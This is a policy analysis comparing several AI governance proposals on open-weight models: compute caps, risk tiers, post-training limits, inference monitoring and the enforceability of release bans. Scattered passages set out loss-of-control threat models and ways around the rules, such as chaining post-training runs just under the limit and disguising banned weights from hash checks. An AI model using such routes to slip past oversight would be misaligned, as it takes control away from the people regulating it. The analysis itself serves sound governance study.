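| DeepSeek-V3, 3×10²⁴ FLOP | Train: yes, with a safety case. Publish: doubtful | Train: no | Probably RT-1. Train: yes. Publish: probably, with a safety case if an authority asks | Tier 3. Train: yes, under strict rules. Publish: presumably not |
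| gpt-oss-120b, 5×10²⁴ FLOP | Train: yes, with a safety case. Publish: unlikely | Train: no | RT-2 or RT-3. Train: after registration or approval. Publish: only if modified copies stay safe | Tier 3. Train: yes, under strict rules. Publish: presumably not |
| Llama 3, 4×10²⁵ FLOP | Train: with a licence and a safety case. Publish: very unlikely | Train: no | Probably RT-1. Train: yes, but report the compute. Publish: probably, with a safety case if an authority asks | Tier 4. Train: no |
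| Kimi K3.1 Pro, compute unknown | Train: with a safety case, and a licence if above 10²⁵ FLOP. Publish: almost certainly not | Train: almost certainly not | Probably RT-3. Train: after approval. Publish: almost certainly not | Tier 3 or 4. Train: only if below 10²⁵ FLOP. Publish: presumably not |
| AlphaFold, 2×10²⁰ FLOP | Train: yes, with a short safety case. Publish: probably | Train: yes, without a report. Publish: yes | RT-1. Train: yes. Publish: yes, with a safety case if an authority asks | Tier 1. Train: yes. Publish: presumably |

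The MIRI column follows directly from the numbers, and the treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would place the models the same way. The ControlAI and Aguirre columns are less certain because they depend on how a regulator would apply capability rules. Neither plan assigns any of the four open models to a category.

The Center for AI Policy's model bill only partly fits the table. It would put the small model and AlphaFold in its low-concern tier. It would rate the other models with known compute as medium concern or higher, which means their developers would need the government's permission.

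### Why the answers differ

MIRI's plan is the strictest for four of the models and the most lenient for the other two. Under it, a developer that stays below 10²² FLOP needs no safety case and doesn't have to tell anyone about the model. ControlAI would require a safety case for every AI system, however small.

Some models that can run on a good laptop fall outside this exempt zone. A model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to do so, but developers now train models of that size on very large amounts of text. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10²³ FLOP. Under MIRI's November draft, inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve that training run. Under Gladstone's example rules, the developer would have to test the model on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and a score of 70% would move it into Tier 3.

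The largest difference is between MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre's of 10²⁷. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models were already above MIRI's cap in mid-2025. No model was above Aguirre's cap when he proposed it.

The two caps have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want general capabilities to stop advancing before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Aguirre distinguishes development that governments must prohibit from development they must manage. He puts runaway growth to superintelligence in the first group, where he thinks definitions should be as crisp as possible, and uses the compute cap to prevent it. He puts powerful general models in the second group, where he expects many grey areas that liability and the risk tiers are meant to handle.

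Liability would have little effect on the models in the table. All those with known compute are below 10²⁶ FLOP, so their developers could probably use Aguirre's safe harbour for low compute. Nearly all the restrictions on these models would therefore have to come from the tiers.

Aguirre's tiers follow ability, so his rules would probably be easier on Llama 3 than on gpt-oss-120b, even though Llama 3 took about eight times as much compute. He counts GPT-4, which Llama 3 resembles, as general but not expert-level. He counts OpenAI's o3 as expert-level, and gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model more like o3. Because gpt-oss-120b can also use tools, a regulator might decide that people could easily make it autonomous and put it in RT-3. Gladstone's example rules are stricter on Llama 3. They prohibit training it but allow a company to train gpt-oss-120b and keep the weights private.

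A model can also change tier with little extra training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3's base model further, and Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total training compute at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, not much more than V3's. The extra training was probably enough to move the model from RT-1 to RT-2 under Aguirre's definitions, but it would make little difference under a compute threshold.

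This is an argument for rules about ability, but those rules require a company to register a model or get approval before training, when nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do. A company could expect an RT-1 model and discover afterwards that it had built an RT-3 model without permission. Aguirre himself calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and then decide whether they are deeply unsafe, partly because people will want to use whatever they paid to build. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring approval for any model with a reasonable chance of reaching RT-3, but then many weaker models would need approval too.

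ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is between the two caps, but it triggers a licence requirement instead of a ban. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b are both below it, so whether their developers could publish them would depend on the safety case. V3 is more likely to pass, but only because it is weaker.

Aguirre sees ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, as compatible with his own but more centralised. He says that it uses categorical prohibitions where his plan uses graduated restrictions, and that it would route all frontier development through a single international body. He would endorse it too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his plan does.

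### How the plans separate general from narrow

Every plan would allow AlphaFold's open release, partly because the model is so small. Whether a larger specialised model could be released openly would depend more on how each plan distinguishes general systems from narrow ones.

Aguirre defines generality in his tiers and, in his liability rules, defines a narrow system as one with a "fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which its developer specifically designed and trained it. A model could meet neither definition. For example, a model that handles any question about chemistry might be too limited to be strongly general and too flexible to be narrow. It would then lack one of the three properties that determine its tier, but its developer could not claim the safe harbour for narrow systems.

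MIRI's drafts rely on exceptions to the compute limits. The November draft's research rules come closer to a definition, because they permit work on specific applications if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". But that test applies only to research, and a developer whose training run exceeds the cap still needs an exception.

ControlAI describes "tool" or "narrow" systems as lacking the capabilities that make AI dangerous to develop and disloyal to its users. A developer therefore has to show that a model is safe in this sense before it counts as narrow. Developers do declare a model's purposes for the application licence, but that licence covers only products built on a licensed model.

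Gladstone's example rules have no category for narrow systems. The MMLU test identifies models with broad knowledge, but the compute thresholds apply to all models, including narrow ones.

### A coding model

Suppose a company uses 2×10²⁴ FLOP to train a programming assistant, half on general text and half on code. Aguirre expects developers with limited compute to split it roughly this way. He thinks the result would be superhuman ability in a narrow range of tasks, supported by near-human general intelligence.

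Aguirre's own definitions classify this model badly. It is general, since it can also answer questions about history or law. But a general model counts as strong in intelligence only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, and this one does so only in programming. If it also works autonomously, it has two of the three properties and belongs in RT-2. A literal reading of the rules would therefore keep a superhuman programmer out of RT-3 because it was mediocre at everything else, even though programming is most of what an AI needs to help build its successor. A regulator could avoid this by treating programming as an especially risky use, a category Aguirre allows for, though his example is virology.

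Under MIRI's November draft, the model is at twice the cap and needs an exception, which requires the Director-General to consider it safe and neither the United States nor China to object. An exception seems unlikely for a system that could speed up AI research, which the agreement is meant to stop. The company could still train a version below 10²⁴ FLOP if the inspectors approved, and then publish it.

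ControlAI would not require a training licence for the model, but its prohibitions on breaking into networks and improving other AI would make it very hard to publish. Gladstone's example rules would put the model in Tier 3 because of its compute alone.

### A large biology model

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of thumb, this takes about 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the coding model. The biology model might help someone design a more dangerous virus, though it can't hold a conversation or write software.

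The model is above MIRI's cap, but it has a much better chance of an exception than the coding model. Medical technology is among the activities that could qualify, and the November draft encourages research on drug discovery. If the laboratory got an exception, no article would prohibit it from publishing the weights. The technical body could perhaps require secrecy as part of its oversight, though the draft doesn't mention this.

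ControlAI's plan would be even easier to satisfy. The model is below the threshold for a training licence, and nothing about it suggests that it would escape, copy itself or improve other AI. The laboratory could write a short safety case about those capabilities and then probably publish the model.

Aguirre's basic tiers would put the model in RT-1 at most, because it is narrow and passive. But he thinks an expert virology system should go in a higher tier, and notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, took a somewhat similar approach to biological capabilities. In RT-2, the laboratory would need a safety case and independent audits before publishing the model.

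Under Gladstone's example rules, the laboratory could train the model but presumably not publish it. The model would score very poorly on MMLU, but its compute would still put it in Tier 3.

So the plan that is strictest on language models might allow this model's public release, while a plan with a much higher compute cap might not, because MIRI and ControlAI designed their rules mainly around AI that acts against people's wishes. Scher and colleagues list biological weapons among the risks of AI and argue that a halt would also reduce misuse. That is a good argument about general models, which the cap stops from improving, but it doesn't apply to a specialised model exempt from the cap unless whoever grants the exemption also checks for misuse.

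### Combining narrow models

Publishing narrow models could also undermine the boundary. Aguirre suggests that developers build capable systems from several limited components, with people supervising how they work together. The whole system would be general and highly capable, even though no component would be close to AGI.

A company that runs such a system can keep the supervision in place. If it published the components, each might qualify for a low tier, and anyone could connect them without the supervision. The combined system might belong in RT-3, but the company would not have built it. Regulators would need to assess what people could build from a model as well as what it could do alone.

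### How a fixed cap weakens

As algorithms improve, reaching a given capability takes less compute, so MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would eventually allow models as capable as those Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows today. This would happen once the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 1,000. If it falls threefold every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, that would take about 6.3 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3). It would take about 3.9 years if the compute needed fell sixfold every year, and about 7.5 years at the 2.5-fold rate that Aguirre cites for image recognition.

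Under the same trend, later models could match those in the table with less training compute. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within MIRI's cap by the end of 2025, and could train one below 10²² FLOP, without asking permission, in early 2030. An equivalent of gpt-oss-120b would fit under the cap from about January 2027. MIRI's list of approved techniques and its limits on research are meant to prevent this, so the trend would continue at full speed only if they failed.

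All of the plans with thresholds let somebody change them:

| Plan | Who can lower the threshold |
|---|---|
| MIRI's November draft | The Director-General, for thirty days in an emergency; after that, the United States and China must both agree |
| MIRI's September draft | The Director-General, for thirty days in an emergency; after that, a majority of the council members voting must agree |
| Aguirre | National governments at first, then an international agency after discussion with member countries |
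| ControlAI | The regulator's expert board, which sets the thresholds for licences |
| Gladstone | The new licensing agency |

Aguirre's agency could also raise the cap if that seemed safe, for instance if developers could prove their systems safe. ControlAI's board could lower the licence threshold, which would bring more models into the licensing system but would not by itself prohibit any.

One reader of *On the Gladstone Report* doubted that regulators would ever use a power to lower the threshold, and concluded that the first threshold might have to be low enough to exclude GPT-4. MIRI's cap is low enough, since GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as it allows. Aguirre's cap would allow GPT-4 because it is nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute.

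The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall along with the cap on training. Scher and colleagues note that, at a threefold annual rate of improvement, the size of cluster that governments need to monitor also shrinks threefold each year. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and 0.6 after three years, when anyone with a single H100 would be over the limit.

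## What happens to models whose weights are already public?

MIRI's November draft would let people keep and run models whose weights are already public, because its drafters see no feasible way to prevent it. They think governments could still prevent large modifications, so the draft prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train an existing model. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above the training cap in mid-2025, many of them already public.

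The number has grown since, with releases such as Kimi K2.5, and the count leaves out the variants that people make from each release.

Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. Anyone may do this training without notifying anybody if it uses less than 10²² FLOP. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP falls under the usual rules for the middle band.

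Running an old model would be legal, but a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. One way to ensure this is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training by 2025 methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

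The rules are stricter for a country that leaves the agreement. During a twelve-month notice period, it would have to help inspectors make sure it could no longer deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds", which seem to include the larger old open models. It would also have to hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. But even a trillion-parameter model fits on 16 H100s, so people there could still run private copies.

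### How much post-training the limit allows

At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s perform about 1.58×10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach the post-training limit in:

10²³ ÷ (1.58×10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

Most fine-tuning takes far less. The rule of thumb for training compute, six times the parameters times the tokens, also gives a rough figure for fine-tuning if every pass through the examples counts separately. Here are three illustrative runs:

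| Fine-tuning run | Compute | Share of the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters; 10,000 examples of 500 tokens; three passes | 7×10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.0007% | 45 seconds |
| 405 billion parameters; 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens; five passes | 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP | 0.12% | 2 hours |
| 70 billion parameters; 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens; two passes | 3.4×10²¹ FLOP | 3.4% | 2.5 days |

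The first run is one a hobbyist might do to give a small model a particular writing style. The third uses as many examples as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into smaller models, though the other numbers are assumptions. All three runs are below 10²² FLOP, so nobody would have to report them. They would take longer in practice, since few people use their chips as efficiently as MIRI assumes. Memory can also be a problem with the largest models, but people can get around this by training only a small set of added parameters.

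Large-scale reinforcement learning is much more likely to exceed the limit. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 this way for three extra weeks. At MIRI's assumed speed, 56 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in that time, and Mistral probably used many more. The extra training for DeepSeek's R1 probably used several times the limit. Scher and colleagues' compute estimates for R1 and its predecessor V3 differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, though both are rounded.

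The limit would therefore let people adapt old models to their own purposes, but stop a company from openly using a large amount of compute to improve one. It would be harder to enforce against someone working in secret. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could perform 5×10²³ operations in a year, five times the limit.

People may not even need to break the rule. The draft applies the limit to each post-training run and doesn't specify whether successive runs add up. Somebody with 16 H100s could do a run of just under 10²² FLOP every week or so, each starting from the result of the last. A regulator would presumably regard this as evasion, but would first have to detect it.

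### Small runs can make large improvements

The amount of compute used in post-training doesn't reliably indicate how much a model improves. In distillation, for example, a model learns from good solutions that a stronger model has already used a lot of compute to find, so the training itself can take little compute. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using distillation to improve old models.

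This makes it harder to decide which models are safe to leave in circulation. *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, an online post about open models, calls for more research. One reader replied that more research was hardly needed and that the only sensible policy was to avoid open models that could do AI research in the wild. The reader proposed stopping at full autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive and spread without human help.

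Another reader thought this insufficient, because people can draw out a published model's latent abilities much later, after frontier models have acquired them. The reader gave the example of the largest Llama 3 model, which people could by then fine-tune very cheaply on about a thousand examples. If those examples were fairly long, the fine-tuning would resemble the second run in the table, at around a thousandth of MIRI's limit. A test at release could not have shown what the model would do after training on examples that didn't exist yet.

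MIRI relies mainly on research restrictions to prevent this. If nobody may develop or publish better training methods, people can improve old models only as far as the methods known when the agreement began allow. That could still be a considerable improvement, since the best closed models would remain available to generate training examples. Scher and colleagues also warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would pose a major risk to the agreement, perhaps with little notice. Lowering the post-training limit would do little to prevent fine-tuning that takes two hours on 16 chips.

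### What ControlAI's rules would mean for existing models

Since ControlAI's submission and briefs don't mention open-weight models, the treatment of those already public has to follow from the general rules.

The training licence would have little effect on these models, because their training is over. Meta trained Llama 3 with about four times the compute that would require a licence, but no such licence existed. The application licence covers products built on a licensed model, so a regulator could decide that products built on Llama 3 need no licence, or that nobody may build on Llama 3 until somebody obtains a licence for it. The first reading would exempt some of the largest old models from rules that apply to new ones, and the second could suddenly make a lot of working software illegal.

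The requirement for a safety case is more likely to affect these models, because it covers deployment as well as development. Suppose a hospital has been running Llama 3 on its own server since 2024 to summarise patients' notes. Once the law took effect, the hospital might have to argue that the model won't copy itself, escape or improve itself, even though the hospital didn't build the model and has never seen the training data. It could base a reasonable argument on how it uses the model, for instance on a server with no internet connection. Meta could help by writing a general safety case for all users, but it might have no legal duty to do so for a model it released years earlier.

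*A Narrow Path* would also restrict how people modify old models. Its prohibition on AIs improving AIs applies to "found systems", which include every public language model. Fine-tuning an old model on examples written by people would probably not break this rule, though the result might need a new safety case. Fine-tuning it on examples written by another language model probably would, however little compute it took. As written, the rule is much stricter than MIRI's limit, which allows improvements that take little compute, but it would be very hard to enforce on home computers.

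A regulator might choose to leave most old models alone. The plan's first phase aims to prevent anyone from developing AI that people can't control, which does not describe a language model from 2024. Leniency would also be easier politically. starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticised the plan's safety conditions, considered them fairly costly and expected the necessary measures to be fairly unpopular. Applying those measures to software that hospitals and businesses already relied on would surely make them even less popular.

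### What Aguirre's rules would mean for existing models

None of the detailed rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* is specifically about weights that are already public. The plan's initial pause covers only new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, far more compute than any open model with a public estimate has used.

The accounting rules count the compute used to train the original model as part of any fine-tuned version. If a company spent an afternoon fine-tuning Llama 3, the result would count as having taken slightly more than 4×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the reporting threshold. Thousands of small companies might have to file reports if regulators counted this way. But the US rule for registering runs could also mean only the new computation, in which case the company would have nothing to register. MIRI's draft wouldn't require the company to report the run under either interpretation.

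The risk tiers put duties on deployment, and offering an already public model to customers is arguably deployment. A cloud company that ran an open model strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would then need a safety case and a killswitch that nobody could remove. It could provide both for its own service, where customers would never handle the weights, but not for the copies that other people ran.

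Strict liability applies to operating a dangerous system as well as creating one, so a host could become liable for an old model that it kept running after the law changed. As with new models, the safe harbour for low compute would protect hosts of nearly all open models whose training compute is known.

Aguirre recognises that rules introduced after a release can do little. He writes that a level of capability is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" once it has spread, and he expects regulating existing powerful systems to become both harder and more necessary over the next decade. His main remedy is caution about what developers build and release.

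He also sees a lot of value in existing AI. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth if people stopped building larger models but kept refining and fine-tuning the ones they had. Much of that growth would depend on the freedom to modify old models, which also makes them hard to control.

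### The models judged safe in 2025

Leaving old models alone is reasonable only if they are not too dangerous. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for merely running them to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Aguirre had similarly judged in March 2025 that society could probably manage AI tools, at least if they stayed "comparable in power and capability to today's most cutting-edge systems".

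Open models have since caught up with the closed models that existed when MIRI made its judgement. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro had done so by April 2026. On Raschka's index, which is more favourable to open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September 2026, about a year after the judgement.

If MIRI's agreement took effect now, the public would keep models considerably stronger than the ones the drafters had in mind, so a government could not simply rely on that judgement. It may still be right about today's open models, since the drafters never claimed that anything stronger than the AI of 2025 would be dangerous.

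The draft also has no routine procedure for rechecking the old models. Its technical body can require tests of models that developers train or post-train under the agreement. It could presumably download and test an unmodified open model, but the article on testing doesn't require this, and the draft provides no response if the results are bad.

### What the newer open models can do

The evidence for dangerous capabilities is clearest in cyber ability. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released after August 2025, and Epoch AI showed how cheaply GLM-5.3 could produce attacks on Firefox. If the world stopped training new frontier models, people could still use GLM-5.3 for such attacks, and no limit on post-training would prevent that.

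The leading American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on the test of Chrome vulnerabilities. The open models' results show that they can help someone do serious damage, but not that they could cause a catastrophe.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, criticises the US government for using an export control to shut down two of Anthropic's closed models. It points out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Chinese models it calls comparable, became available to anyone at about the same time. The article concedes that this doesn't prove parity with Mythos, and the later results on Chrome suggest that "comparable" was too generous. Even so, the government could have Anthropic's models switched off at once but had no similar way to switch off GLM-5.2.

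*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the public evidence as incomplete on whether today's models are already too dangerous to release openly. It takes AISI's results to mean that policy should depend on how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous abilities, not simply on whether its weights are open. This makes sense while the frontier is moving, because defenders can use stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. A halt would remove part of that advantage. Defenders could keep using the best closed models from before the agreement but wouldn't get better ones, while attackers would learn to make fuller use of the open models they already had.

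The case for concern is less direct for biology. Casper and colleagues note that closed developers had reported their models were approaching critical risk thresholds, which for these companies include help with biological weapons. Open models were thought to be six to twelve months behind, so Casper and colleagues concluded that they could soon cross such thresholds too. If the same lag applied to biology, some open models would have reached that point during 2026.

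But this is an inference from a general lag, and it could be wrong about any particular model. A developer may have filtered information about dangerous biology out of the training data, or the model may be much better at programming than at science. To test a model convincingly, evaluators would have to fine-tune it first, as a malicious user might.

MIRI's judgement was mainly about AI research, and the cyber results are only indirect evidence for it. A model that can carry out a long attack on a network can also write code, run it and correct its mistakes for hours, which is useful in AI research. But research also involves choosing which experiments are worth doing and interpreting ambiguous results, and attacking a known piece of software hardly tests these skills. Current open models can surely help a competent researcher work faster, but it is much less clear that they could replace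 one.

Open models could weaken MIRI's agreement even if they replaced only some technical staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Because the number is small, governments could interview many of them, keep track of where they work, and protect whistleblowers. A secret project that used an open model in place of most of its staff would need to recruit fewer people, so there would be fewer who might report it.

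### What it would take to control inference

Scher and colleagues would extend controls to inference if an existing AI could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI development. These controls would have to be more invasive than the measures in their draft.

Some of the necessary monitoring already exists for closed models. Many AI companies look for users who seem to be developing biological weapons, for example, though the drafters are unsure how comprehensive this is. An inspector could ask a company to look for illegal AI research as well. When people run an open model privately, no company can monitor them, so the authorities would have to control the hardware.

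MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a poor fit for that purpose, because the drafters chose it with training in mind. Suppose that an open model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them to produce each token. At two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 10¹¹ operations. Sixteen H100s have a theoretical speed of 3.2×10¹⁶ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but inference often uses only a small part of this because the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. If they manage 2%, they produce:

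0.02 × (3.2×10¹⁶) ÷ 10¹¹ ≈ 6,400 tokens per second

That is enough to run more than a hundred copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens per second, faster than anyone can read. A cluster that would need two years to reach MIRI's training cap could therefore do something like the work of a sizeable team of programmers, all day, without any inspector knowing.

However, a team like that would have trouble doing AI research, because its experiments would need the same 16 chips it runs on. Frontier developers test their ideas on far more hardware. The danger would be greater if the team were looking for methods that need very little compute, since MIRI fears such methods could undermine the agreement anyway.

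The drafters suggest that governments might eventually lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents. This would halve the number of copies but would not stop people from running the largest open models. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s. But people often compress weights to half a byte per parameter with a modest loss of quality, which shrinks the model to about 500 gigabytes, small enough to fit. An H100-equivalent measures only computing speed, so someone willing to wait longer for answers could also stay far below the limit by using slower chips and plenty of ordinary memory.

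Smaller models would be even harder to control. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters needs only about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. If someone found a way to make a model of that size dangerous, perhaps by fine-tuning it on examples from a much stronger one, governments would have to monitor personal computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether that is possible.

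## Could these rules be enacted and enforced?

A government that wanted to avoid policing personal computers would have to act earlier, when a developer trains a model or publishes its weights. A release ban would be much harder to enforce than a training cap, because the government would have to control files and the people who publish them rather than chips.

### Enforcing a training cap

Few companies can make the most advanced chips, a large cluster needs a building and a lot of electricity, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and Aguirre's remote controls in the hardware both rely on these constraints. Chip smuggling also does less damage than a leak of model weights, because smugglers who divert 1% of a country's chips get about 1% of its computing power, while one leaked copy of a model's weights may eventually give everyone the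 model.

American export controls show how rules about chips can fail. Chinese developers who couldn't buy restricted chips rented time on them in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department didn't issue an interim rule against this until 16 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist about a year later.

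Governments may also want to sell chips. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If Alibaba's 75,000 chips were as fast as H100s and ran at the speed MIRI assumes, they could reach MIRI's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours. A government that sold this many chips could enforce the cap only if somebody monitored the data centres that received them.

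### Whom a release ban could bind

A developer normally has the only copies of a model until it publishes them, so it is the easiest party to control. A company such as Amazon has offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of a court. The threat of prosecution would probably stop most releases by domestic companies, though it would be less effective against hackers or an employee who leaked the weights.

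Rules could also target the sites that distribute models. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recommends placing legal duties on GitHub and Hugging Face because the files pass through them. A site could remove a banned model's page and block exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Companies already use hashes to check that model files are genuine. According to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash does this with the models it uses.

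Hashes are much less useful for finding disguised copies. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so someone could fine-tune or compress a banned model and upload it under another name. The site would have to compare the weights themselves or test what each upload can do, which would be a huge task because people make so many variants of popular models.

People can also share weights without a central site. Mistral released its first model in 2023 through a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other's computers. Over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second, downloading a terabyte, enough for a trillion-parameter model, would take:

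8×10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

That is inconvenient, but it wouldn't stop anyone who really wanted the model.

Cloud providers are a more promising target, because most people don't own the hardware to run the largest models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer open models to customers. A law could forbid them from serving a particular model, and they would have little choice but to comply.

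Such a law would affect a lot of ordinary use. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren takes this figure from a November report by the House homeland security committee's Republicans and the House select committee on China. According to the report, such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because it leaves out private computers.

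A ban on cloud providers hosting open models would not stop people from running them privately on their own servers. Airbnb would have to replace the Chinese model that answers its customers, while a criminal with a few servers could keep using one. But cloud providers matter more for preventing superintelligence than for preventing crime, because running thousands of copies of a strong model for AI research requires a data centre.

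Banning one service can do little to keep people from using an open model. Italy quickly banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, but CEPS points out that people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. Investigations in 13 jurisdictions also showed that rules were hard to enforce against a foreign developer.

### Why one country's ban would fail

If the United States had banned the open release of strong general-purpose models in autumn 2026, Amazon could not have published Ergo, but Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. The best open model in the world would have been just as good, and Americans could still have downloaded it.

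American companies would have had good reasons to use Chinese open models. The House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Companies also like that they can modify open models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. An article in Just Security argues that ending open-weight development in the United States probably wouldn't slow China, but would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models.

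A national ban could still stop an American company from publishing a model stronger than any already open. This would change little for now, because the leading American developers keep their best models private, but it would matter if one of them decided to release its best model.

Joint bans by the United States, China and the European Union would do far more, since they would cover Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Developers elsewhere could try to replace these companies, but they would need a large supply of chips, which the same governments could restrict. Chip controls would therefore make a release ban easier to enforce.

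### What EU law requires of open models

The EU's AI Act does not ban open release. It exempts open general-purpose models from some duties, such as providing technical documentation, but CEPS explains that a model loses this exemption if it poses "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as ControlAI's training licence. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

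The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These release conditions are much milder than those in the plans, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model. They could become demanding if the Commission decided that a developer cannot adequately reduce a model's risks once anyone can retrain it.

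Like ControlAI's threshold, the EU AI Act's threshold misses Kimi K2.5 but covers the older and weaker Llama 3. The European Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 as a model with systemic risk. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open model this would do little more than remove the official download page.

The Act also applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market, and requires those whose models pose systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU. CEPS thinks that the law as written is mostly adequate, but that a representative helps little when copies of the model file spread. It wants the EU's AI Office to test models for dangerous cyber abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report.

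### The American measures of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which instructs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of cyber ability. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises mandatory licensing of a model's development, publication or release.

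Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July, the administration approved a broad launch.

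The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. Two cases are weak evidence of a system, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best models has good reason to treat a request as an order.

Trump's AI framework barely applies to open models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as closed-source and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

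The administration has not published the framework, so these details come from people who spoke to Axios. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question which models the framework covers. If the reported definition is right, an American company might be able to avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, though the government could perhaps still block publication with an export order.

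The American measures therefore do almost the opposite of a release ban. They restrict models that a developer can switch off, but not openly released models, which nobody can switch off. They are also much weaker than ControlAI's proposed licences, which would have a basis in law and apply before training.

### Export controls and published weights

The Biden administration introduced the first American export control on model weights in January 2025. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but excluded any whose weights were public. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time.

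The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since a hostile government would have no reason to steal them. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the administration promised a replacement but left its form and timing unclear. The administration's November 2026 rules restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). These rules address who can train a model and do not cover who can publish one.

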